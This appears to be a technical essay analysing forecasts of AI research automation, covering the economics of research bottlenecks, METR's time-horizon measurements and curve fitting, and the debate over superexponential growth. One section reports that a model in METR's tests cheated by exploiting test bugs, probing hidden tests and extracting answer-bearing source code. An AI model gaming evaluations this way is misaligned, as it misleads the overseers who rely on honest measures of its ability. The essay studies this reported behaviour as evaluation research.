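| 10 | 1.7-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold |
| 100 | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 1.7-fold |
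| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.0-fold | 2.0-fold |

The values in the three columns are similar up to 90% automation, because even the Cobb-Douglas form gives labour little weight. They diverge only when uplift becomes very large. The AI Futures Project is very uncertain about that extreme. Its 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research is 2-fold to 201-fold.

A commenter on Kwa's post tested the point by replacing the Cobb-Douglas form in his code with a CES function. The commenter had expected the substitution parameter to be crucial, as most economists would, but the change delayed 99% automation by perhaps two years. The commenter then set β so high that software efficiency stopped improving, and the model still reached 99% by 2045 through growth in compute alone. Kwa's model therefore forecasts near-full automation even without feedback from automation to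 software, though that feedback changes the date. The shape of the automation curve and the assumed growth of compute matter more.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, make the general case that bottlenecks limit the effects of automation. They model the US economy as a collection of essential tasks and call the scarce ones "weak links". Their elasticity of substitution is 0.3, which corresponds to ρ = −2.3 and is close to the AI Futures Model's −2.

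If AI made a set of tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output in their model would rise by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of total cost that those tasks account for and σ is the elasticity. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for cognitive work worth a third of output would raise it by less than 20%. These gains are so small partly because the formula leaves the displaced workers out. In the research models, most of the uplift comes from moving people to the tasks that AI cannot do.

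Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and the ideas produce more automation. In one version, machines keep improving relative to people at the pace of US private business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Automation takes about 40 years to remove the weak links in this version, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

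The two sides nearly agree about substitution but disagree about speed. According to Jones and Tonetti, automation has taken over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and about 4% in the computer industry. In the worked example above, AI takes over 46% of the remaining research tasks each year. For Kwa too, the crux is whether AI research is much easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

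The historical rates are a weak guide to that question. They describe whole industries over decades, including physical work, whereas an AI company could adopt a new tool within weeks. They also rely on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to label whether each task was automated in a given decade, a step the two economists call "heroic". Halving the measured automation rate changes several of their results substantially. But the weak-link argument does not depend on these rates. If even a few per cent of research tasks remain unautomated, they will limit the speed of research, however quickly AI takes over the others.

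Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other research sectors leads within six years to a singularity, meaning growth that becomes infinite in finite time.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a 2025 LessWrong post, raised this objection against the AI Futures Project's scenario, arguing that it ignored the parts of research that AI would not speed up. One of the scenario's authors replied that the analysis had taken such bottlenecks into account, though with great uncertainty. In December 2025, however, the project in effect conceded part of the objection when it moved its forecast of full coding automation back by about three to five years, largely because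 it now expected smaller speed-ups before that point.

### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

An acceleration is self-sustaining only if growth keeps speeding up while staff and compute stay fixed, so that better AI is the only thing driving it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses this condition as a reproduction number, which compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. Progress can still be rapid when the number is below 1 if something else drives it.

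Acceleration is never self-sustaining in Kwa's model. A 1% rise in software efficiency raises uplift by v × f per cent and research output by α × v × f per cent, while diminishing returns reduce the growth rate by β per cent. Self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires α × v × f to exceed β, but α × v × f is at most 0.23 and β is at least 0.3 (calculated from Kwa's parameter ranges). Software efficiency in his simulations grows enormously, but at a declining rate.

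Davidson and Houlden study the period after AI has replaced every researcher. From then on AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency, so the condition is that r, the labour exponent divided by β, exceeds 1. They estimate r at 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and put the chance that progress at first accelerates at about 60%. The middle of Kwa's ranges gives an r of 0.33. The two forecasts use nearly the same equation but differ on whether progress would accelerate because they use different parameter values. Part of the gap arises because Davidson and Houlden adjust r upward to account for AI researchers getting smarter as well as more numerous.

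Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to check the condition against data. In their version, the product of three quantities must exceed 1:

- The return to research is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be roughly threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1.
- The response of capability to software is 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for every 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency.
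- The response of research effort to capability is the unknown. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the third quantity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when nobody had clear evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. Over 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded, so the feedback falls short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but also that the return per point is rising.

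The comparison of the measured 9% return with the 15% threshold is uncertain. One estimate cited in the paper has software efficiency growing tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to 7%, below the measured return. A larger correction lowers the return, because the fourfold uplift applies only to people's work and research also needs compute. If labour has a weight of 23.5%, a fourfold uplift raises research effort by only 2% a point. (The 7% and 2% figures are calculated from the paper's formula.) So the conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is probably right for the period studied.

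Under Kwa's curve, a given amount of progress raises uplift by a percentage proportional to the automated share, so the percentage gain is 2.4 times as large at 90% automation as at 37.5%. This gain levels off if the curve's ceiling is 100%, but keeps growing until AI can do everything if the ceiling is 105%. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

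Cunningham and colleagues also describe a bottleneck inside software efficiency, which both forecasting models treat as a single number. Suppose training an AI uses equal amounts of compute on two processes, and AI makes one a thousand times more efficient while the other stays the same. Total efficiency only doubles, which is another example of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, as in making a model run faster, and least with new architectures, which take many to test. The result could be a growth spurt that ends once the easy component can't be improved much further.

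Some algorithmic improvements may also pay off only in larger training runs. The models multiply software efficiency by compute, which assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales and 1.5-fold at small ones. If this difference is inherent to the algorithms, automated researchers could not turn their discoveries into capability any faster than their company could add compute.

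### Data

Neither model has a separate term for data. One reader of Kwa's post found this troubling, because AI improves by learning from examples and researchers need realistic tasks to tell whether a new idea works. The reader accepted that experiments can supply some of those examples, but said someone still has to gather information from the real world to learn which tasks are realistic. Davidson had already said that leaving out the cost of data felt like a significant limitation of his own earlier model.

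Davidson and Houlden count better data as part of software, which they define as every source of AI progress except additional compute. Under this definition, past growth in software efficiency already includes the gains from data, so a forecast that extrapolates that growth also extrapolates those gains.

This works as bookkeeping, but it assumes that data responds to research effort as algorithms do. Cunningham and colleagues cite conflicting views on this. One author holds that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, while another group finds that most algorithmic progress lets AI learn more from the data it has, which would make a shortage less likely. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that better filtering of the text used in early training gives a one-time gain, and that AI could help build the practice environments used later. If the most valuable data comes from real-world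 projects that take months, extra AI labour will do little to shorten the wait, and a high automated share will add less to software efficiency than the Jones equation implies.

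## How a time horizon is measured and what it says about real work

### From timed people to a fitted curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's procedure, which starts by timing people on tasks that a computer can score. METR paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks. One of the easiest is to pick the shell script out of four file names, which takes three seconds, and one of the hardest is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task, so that one very slow person does not dominate the average.

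Each AI then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current routine. It works through a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues counted each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a continuous score, an attempt succeeded if it reached a threshold set at human performance.

The last step is to fit the success curve. Written without the logistic function, the success rate at task length t and 50% horizon h is

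p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

and solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

h_p = h × ((1−p)/p)^(1/β)

At 80%, the fraction (1−p)/p is one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). The slope β alone therefore determines the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original tasks at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The GPT-5 figures come from METR's results as posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, and the slopes are calculated from the two horizons.

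| AI | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.585 |

By the 50% horizon, Opus 4.5 was twice as capable as GPT-5. By the 80% horizon, the two were nearly equal.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% standard, arguing that a test an AI can pass while failing half the time cannot show reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that choosing a 50% or an 80% success rate hardly affects the long-run trend, since the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204. Their result supports using either horizon to estimate a growth rate, but it does not help with comparing two particular AIs or judging how much work an AI can do unsupervised.

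METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### The measured series

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1. It revised 53 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The table gives 50% horizons for some leading AIs.

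| AI | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Confidence interval on 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | – | – |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 56 min | 60 min | 32–106 min |
| o3 (April 2025) | 94 min | 121 min | 74–201 min |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 min | 214 min | 117–480 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 289 min | 320 min | 170–729 min |
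| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | – | about 12 h | 5.3–66 h |

The time horizons of older AIs mostly fell and those of newer ones mostly rose, so the trend became steeper. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Chance also affects the estimates. When METR reran five AIs on the original tasks with different testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0.

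The values in the table up to Opus 4.5 predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists its current figures, reports that fixing a mistake in the regularisation lowered recent values by up to 20%. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely, and a stronger penalty flattens the success curve. If an AI solves most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, so too much regularisation exaggerates the horizons of the best AIs.

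The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Within weeks she found her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative, but she did not take the 12 hours literally. To put an upper limit on an AI's horizon, METR needs tasks that the AI fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated.

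Claude Mythos Preview, added in May, reached about 16 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Marcus replies that the suite has plenty of room left at an 80% standard. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was indeed only about 4 hours, but that figure comes from the same fitted curve, whose slope depends partly on the AI's results on the hardest tasks.

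### How good are the human times?

The accuracy of a time horizon depends on the accuracy of the human completion times used to calculate it. Of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the others.

Using estimated task times can distort the time horizon's growth rate as well as its level. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects for which engineers had estimated the repair times. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on these bugs, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks for AIs from the same period. The engineers had underestimated repair times most for the easiest bugs, which made the weaker AIs look worse than they were and the growth look faster.

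Measured times are also biased, because METR averages only the successful attempts. People succeeded in 95% of attempts on the shortest tasks but only 51% on the longer ones, so the times for long tasks come from a more select group. Suppose half of all professionals need 8 hours for a task, the other half need 24, and everyone gives up after 10. METR would record 8 hours, although the geometric mean for the whole group is about 14. This kind of error makes long horizons look too short.

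The time horizon would be shorter, however, if it were measured against people who already know the work. METR uses the times of professionals who are new to each task. On a small set of METR's own coding jobs, contractors new to the code took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AIs' results matched what the contractors' times would predict and were worse than the maintainers' times would suggest. Dividing Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes by 5 and by 18 gives 58 minutes and 16 minutes of a maintainer's time.

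Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed are an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers, and that the benchmark tells us "almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The first criticism has some force, because most of the professionals had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But if they were all twice as fast as typical engineers, every horizon would be half as long as it should be and the doubling time would be unaffected. Only errors whose relative size varies with task length change the trend. The selection effect and the guessed times probably both cause such errors, which are worst for the long tasks on which the newest estimates depend.

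### When a better AI gets a shorter horizon

The success curve has only two parameters, so results on long tasks affect the fit on short ones. Consider an AI that solves 85% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks, with equal numbers of each. A second AI has the same results except that it solves 35% of the 16-hour tasks. Fitting METR's curve without regularisation gives the second AI a longer 50% horizon (181 minutes instead of 111) but a shorter 80% horizon (17 minutes instead of 25). The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks.

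*Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, by guyko81, avoids the problem by using isotonic regression, which assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. On held-out tasks, this refit's squared error is 8% lower than the logistic curve's. It puts Opus 4.5 at 3.7 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%, a ratio of 2.5, compared with 10.7 in METR's original fit. Much of the gap between Opus 4.5's two horizons may therefore come from the shape of METR's curve, though the task suites may differ and the isotonic curve can be erratic when there are few tasks of a given length. The choice of curve affects the growth rate less. The 50% horizon doubles every 130 days in the refit, compared with every 121 days for the logistic curve on the same data.

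### Constant failure rates

METR's curve describes how success falls with length but gives no reason for the fall. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed one in 2025. If an AI has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

p = 2^(−t/h)

Under this model, a task twice as long as the 50% horizon has a 25% success rate, and one three times as long has a 12.5% success rate. The model has one parameter instead of two, so the ratios between horizons are fixed. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is always 1.4% of it.

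A natural extension is the Weibull curve, p = 2^(−(t/h)^k). If k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For example, an AI that has chosen a sound approach in the first hour might be less likely to go wrong in the fifth. The table applies all three curves to the 50% horizon METR gave Opus 4.5. The logistic and Weibull curves also match its 80% horizon, with k = 0.48 for the Weibull (all calculated from the formulas).

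| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.585 | 27 min | 7 seconds | 22% |
| Weibull, k = 0.48 | 27 min | 2.5 seconds | 15% |
| Constant failure rate | 93 min | 4.2 min | 0.3% |

An AI with a 99% horizon of seven seconds would need supervision for nearly everything, while one with a horizon of four minutes could be trusted with many small jobs. METR's data can't be used to tell which estimate is right at 99% reliability. At 80%, the constant-rate estimate is far from METR's 27 minutes but close to the 1.5 hours in the isotonic refit, so the gap between METR's 50% and 80% horizons is weak evidence against Ord's constant-rate model.

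Repeated attempts provide stronger evidence that tasks of the same length differ a great deal in how hard they are for an AI. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If its failure rate per minute of task length were the same for all tasks, it would succeed between 40% and 63% of the time on each one, and only 3% to 7% of tasks would come out the same way six times in a row, compared with the roughly two thirds that actually did.

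The constant-rate idea can survive within each task if different tasks have different rates. When the rates follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1/h, averaging over tasks gives

p = 1/(1 + t/h)

which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1. A wider spread of rates can produce slopes below 1. A low β therefore need not mean that an AI loses its way quickly as a task goes on, because it can also arise from mixing easy and hard tasks of the same length.

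The explanations have different implications for how much retrying helps. If failures were independent and someone could recognise a correct answer, at least one of two attempts at a task with a 50% success rate would succeed 75% of the time. On the third of tasks where GPT-5 always failed, more attempts help little or not at all.

### What counts as a success

Even the success rates in these fits involve judgement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the AI cheated, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using forbidden strategies, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. In one task it submitted programs designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

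How METR counts cheating can substantially change the measured time horizon. Suppose an AI honestly solves half of its five-hour tasks, cheats on a fifth and fails the rest. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if those attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as successes. If its success curve has the same slope as Opus 4.5's and the logits shift equally at every task length, the formula gives 50% horizons of 5, 12 and 21 hours, respectively.

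None of the three treatments shows how often the AI would have succeeded if cheating had been impossible, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Counting cheating as failure probably comes closest for real work, since an employer who asks for a faster program gets nothing from one that fools the tests. But it can understate ability, because an AI that finds a shortcut may never try the honest solution. METR also believes the wording of the scaffold's prompts affects how often an AI cheats. If so, the horizon partly depends on that wording.

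### From a horizon to an automated share

To turn a horizon into an automated share, one needs to know how long the tasks in a job are. If tasks of length tᵢ take up a share wᵢ of people's working time, and the AI succeeds on them at rate p(tᵢ), the automated share is

f = Σ wᵢ × p(tᵢ)

The weights have to be shares of time. A job with equal hours in 15-minute tasks and 16-hour tasks contains 64 short tasks for every long one, so counting tasks would make an AI that can do only the short ones seem able to do nearly the whole job.

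In an invented job, people spend 10% of their time on 15-minute tasks, 20% on one-hour tasks, 40% on four-hour tasks, 20% on 16-hour tasks and 10% on 64-hour tasks. The middle column below adds up the success rates, using the slope of Opus 4.5 throughout. The right-hand column uses a stricter rule, under which the company hands over only tasks that the AI completes at least 80% of the time. Both columns are calculated from the formulas.

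| 50% horizon | Success rates added up | Only tasks with at least 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 33% | 0% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 10% |
| 16 hours | 67% | 30% |
| 64 hours | 80% | 70% |
| 256 hours | 89% | 90% |
| 1,024 hours | 95% | 100% |

Both columns follow an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of the horizon. In the middle column, the midpoint is at four hours, the task length that divides the working time in half. If every task took ten times as long, the midpoint would be at 40 hours. Under the stricter rule, the AI needs an 80% horizon of four hours to reach the midpoint, which means a 50% horizon of 43 hours. The choice of rule therefore moves the midpoint by a factor of more than ten, even though the AI and the job are the same.

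A wider spread of task lengths makes the automation curve less steep. Suppose each kind of task in the example were 16 times as long as the one before, instead of 4 times, with the middle still at four hours. Under the stricter rule, the horizon would have to grow 65,000-fold instead of 256-fold to go from 10% to 100% automation. The effect is much weaker when success rates are added up. The automated share at a 64-hour horizon drops only from 80% to 74%, because the success curve of Opus 4.5 is so shallow that it already spreads automation over a very wide range of horizons, whatever the task lengths.

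A shallow success curve also produces a long tail. In the original example, adding up success rates gives 99% automation only at a horizon of about 20,000 hours, or ten years of full-time work, even though no task takes longer than 64 hours. Near full automation, the share of work not yet automated falls as a power of the horizon, with β as the exponent, so METR's logistic success curve produces the same kind of slow tail as Kwa's logistic automation curve. The stricter rule finishes at a horizon of 685 hours. A forecaster would still need a rule linking compute to the horizon to obtain a slope v in effective compute.

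The example leaves out the ways companies could rearrange the work. METR tries to use tasks that nobody can trivially split, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes another fault. But a real 64-hour project may contain many separable pieces, and an AI could do those long before it could do the whole project. On the other hand, the sum omits the time someone spends noticing and repairing a failed attempt. The weights are a bigger obstacle. METR chose its tasks to cover a range of lengths and skills, so the number of tasks at each length doesn't measure how much of a researcher's week goes to work of that length.

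### Passing a test and doing the job

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, with clear instructions, no colleagues and automatic scoring. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or an environment that changes, and found that AIs did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. Success rose at a similar pace on both, which suggests that messier work has a shorter horizon but the same doubling time. This is modest evidence that the trend extends to real work, because even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically.

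Code can pass tests and still not be good enough to use. In 2025 METR examined work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from open-source projects. The AI passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing solutions METR reviewed was fit to merge into the project without changes. Common faults were missing tests and documentation. In 2026 METR asked project maintainers to judge AI solutions that had passed SWE-bench Verified. After adjusting for the fact that maintainers also reject some human-written code, METR found that they would reject roughly half of the AI solutions.

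If half of passing solutions were unmergeable at every task length, AI could not produce mergeable code more than 50% of the time even on the shortest tasks, and the horizon for usable work would not exist. The penalty is probably smaller on short tasks, and a person can often fix a rejected solution faster than they could write a new one. So these studies show that pass rates overstate how much work AI finishes, but not that half of the benefit disappears.

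AI companies have begun to publish success rates on their own staff's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on this work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Benchmark horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam concludes that the charts are badly misleading about AI's current abilities.

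Part of this gap arises because the two horizons are based on different people's working times. A company's engineers know their own code, whereas METR's times come from newcomers, who may take 5 to 18 times as long. Dividing by those factors leaves a gap of 2 to 8 times unexplained (calculated from the figures above). This range is rough because the contractor comparison covered only a few coding jobs. Naam's benchmark figures are also extrapolations. The 80% horizon of about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, an older AI, is only 15 times OpenAI's figure, and the difference in context could explain all of that. Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October. This is harder to explain by context, because a constant ratio between newcomers' and engineers' times would not affect the growth rate, but the finding covers only a few months.

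METR has been moving towards work that is harder to score. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a speed contest in training a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new evaluations of public AIs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially. AIs did worse on work that needed judgement. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AIs designed for them useful. The best AIs had nonetheless improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below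 the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

METR also has a measure based on money instead of time, the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes it as the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. On the speed contest, METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain. Six AIs with budgets of up to $10,000 had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, while GPT-5's apparent gains were noise. The estimate of what people spend is very uncertain, and this is a single contest that people had already optimised heavily. But the measure includes the cost of failed ideas, and the contestants METR interviewed said they spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

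If an AI is better at some kinds of work than others, the share of a job it automates changes, even if METR measures every horizon correctly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose that in the invented job above, judgement takes up 30% of the time spent on tasks of every length, and the AI's horizon for judgement is 64 times shorter than for the other work. When its horizon on the other work reaches 1,024 hours, the AI automates 86% of the job, instead of the 95% it would automate with that horizon on all the work (calculated by adding up success rates). A forecaster who measured only tasks that can be scored automatically would miss this difference.

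## Deriving the time horizon from effective compute

The AI Futures Model needs the time horizon as a function of effective compute, because METR's trend over calendar time lasts only as long as the inputs to AI research keep growing at the same rate. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Eli Lifland doubted that they would. He argued that companies cannot keep raising their spending on chips at the recent rate for many more years, or keep expanding their staff as fast as Anthropic has (by his estimate, roughly threefold a year).

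### From release dates to effective compute

The model simulates past growth in training compute and software efficiency to get effective compute at each date. Matching these values to METR's time-horizon trend converts the trend from doublings per year to doublings per tenfold increase in effective compute. The model then extends the converted trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point becomes the Automated Coder's requirement, where the automation curve reaches 100%.

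Suppose the horizon doubles every four months while effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in Kwa's inputs. Each doubling then requires a 2.4-fold increase in effective compute. If growth in effective compute slowed to fivefold a year, the same increase would take 6.4 months (calculated from these rates). The trend on METR's chart would bend downwards even though the relation between effective compute and the horizon had not changed.

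The time horizon in the model also differs a little from the one METR measures. Lifland counts an AI as succeeding only if it solves the task at least as efficiently as a person would. The extrapolation assumes a hypothetical extension of METR's task suite to tasks that take people years.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project corrected an error in the conversion. The code had assumed that effective compute was currently growing as fast as it would if people did all the research, because that case is easier to simulate. As AI began to speed up research, this assumption underestimated recent growth in effective compute, so each doubling of the horizon seemed to need less progress than it did. The forward simulation did include AI's help, so it reached the Automated Coder too early.

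For example, suppose effective compute would grow tenfold a year with human researchers alone but grows 13-fold with AI's help, and the horizon doubles three times a year. The old method would match those three doublings to a tenfold increase. Ten doublings would then seem to need a 2,200-fold increase instead of 5,200-fold, and the method would forecast them in 3.0 years instead of 3.3, four months too early. The error grows with AI's contribution. If AI's help made progress 1.7 times as fast as with people alone, close to the speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's November report on Anthropic, the old method would make the remaining wait 41% too short. Both examples assume steady growth.

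### The growth factor

In an exponential trend, every doubling of the horizon takes the same amount of progress. The AI Futures Model allows that amount to change by a constant ratio, the doubling difficulty growth factor g. If the next doubling takes progress d, the one after it takes gd, the third takes g²d, and n doublings take

d + gd + g²d + … + gⁿ⁻¹d = d(1 − gⁿ)/(1 − g)

If g is 1, the sum is nd. If g is below 1, gⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the sum never exceeds d/(1 − g). Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite amount of progress, so the horizon grows superexponentially and becomes infinite at a finite level of effective compute. If g is above 1, each doubling takes more progress than the last, and the horizon grows more slowly than an exponential.

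AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, which explains the older AI 2027 timelines model, equates two work-years with 4,000 hours, so this example uses 2,000 hours per work-year. (Using the 8,760 hours in a calendar year would add 2.1 doublings to every requirement.) An AI with an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which lies between METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, needs 10.4 doublings to reach one work-year and 17.3 to reach 125 work-years. The table, calculated from the formula, gives the progress required, where one unit is the progress needed for the first doubling.

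| Growth factor (g) | To one work-year | To 125 work-years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 13.2 | 26.6 | Never |
| 1 | 10.4 | 17.3 | Never |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 16.0 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5 |

If the trend is exponential, raising the requirement from one work-year to 125 adds 7.0 units of progress. At g = 0.9 it adds only 1.7 units, and at g = 0.8 only 0.4. A forecaster who is confident that g is well below 1 can use a rough estimate of the required horizon but needs a precise one of g, because raising g from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the progress needed to reach an infinite horizon. With g = 0.99 the trend is technically superexponential, but Lifland points out that there are too few doublings for such a small reduction to build up.

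The gaps are much larger when measured in effective compute. If the first doubling takes a 2.4-fold increase, as in the earlier example, an exponential trend reaches 125 work-years after a 2.8 million-fold increase. At g = 0.9, the horizon reaches 125 work-years after a 1,300-fold increase and becomes infinite after a 5,200-fold increase.

Solving the sum for the horizon H after an amount of progress P gives

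H = H₀ × (1 − (1 − g)P/d)^(−k), where k = ln 2/ln(1/g)

and H₀ is today's horizon. At g = 0.9, k is 6.6. For a while this curve is hard to tell from an exponential. After four units of progress, the horizon has doubled 4.8 times at g = 0.9 and 4 times at g = 1. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5 alone is 2.1 doublings wide. The gap between the two curves becomes wider than that only between five and six units, by which time the superexponential curve is already more than halfway to infinity. Measurements of many AIs would reveal the difference somewhat sooner, but still late.

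### Why the horizon might grow superexponentially

Lifland now puts about 90% on superexponential growth, with a wide spread of values for g. In the AI 2027 model he gave exponential and superexponential growth about 45% each, with 10% for something slower.

The main argument against an exponential trend is that the horizon must eventually become infinite, which an exponential never does. AI Futures Project expects that some AI will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, and no finite horizon could describe such an AI. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks a horizon most naturally means the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person, and an AI that outperforms people at every length has no such limit.

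METR's horizon instead depends on the AI's absolute success rate, so an AI could beat people at every length and still fail most of the longest tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, the people METR tested had a horizon of only about an hour by this measure, mainly because they gave up on tasks that were taking too long. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, pointed out that METR's method can also underrate an AI because it averages only the successful human times. If one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task in an hour and an AI does it 30% of the time, METR would put the AI's 50% horizon on such tasks below one hour, although the AI is far better at them than almost anyone. Lifland prefers to imagine a suitable person who keeps working until the task is done. That definition suits his argument better, but METR's data don't follow it.

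A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's post raised a simpler objection. To be superhuman, an AI needs a horizon longer than the work one person can do in a lifetime, which is finite. Fifty work-years is 16 doublings from 1.5 hours. Big software projects take many people, but even 1,000 work-years is only another 4.3 doublings. An exponential trend would reach these horizons, so even if an AI will outperform people on every project they actually undertake, that does not show that g is below 1.

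Even if the horizon must become infinite, we learn little about g from that. In a January note on the limits of its metric, METR (2026) called the argument for an eventually infinite horizon good, but added that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be. The horizon could grow exponentially for another ten doublings and only then bend upwards. Kokotajlo allows that it could also jump. He would then spread the probability of the jump over many years, so that the chance that it has already happened rises smoothly. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty, but it does not make the early part of the curve steeper.

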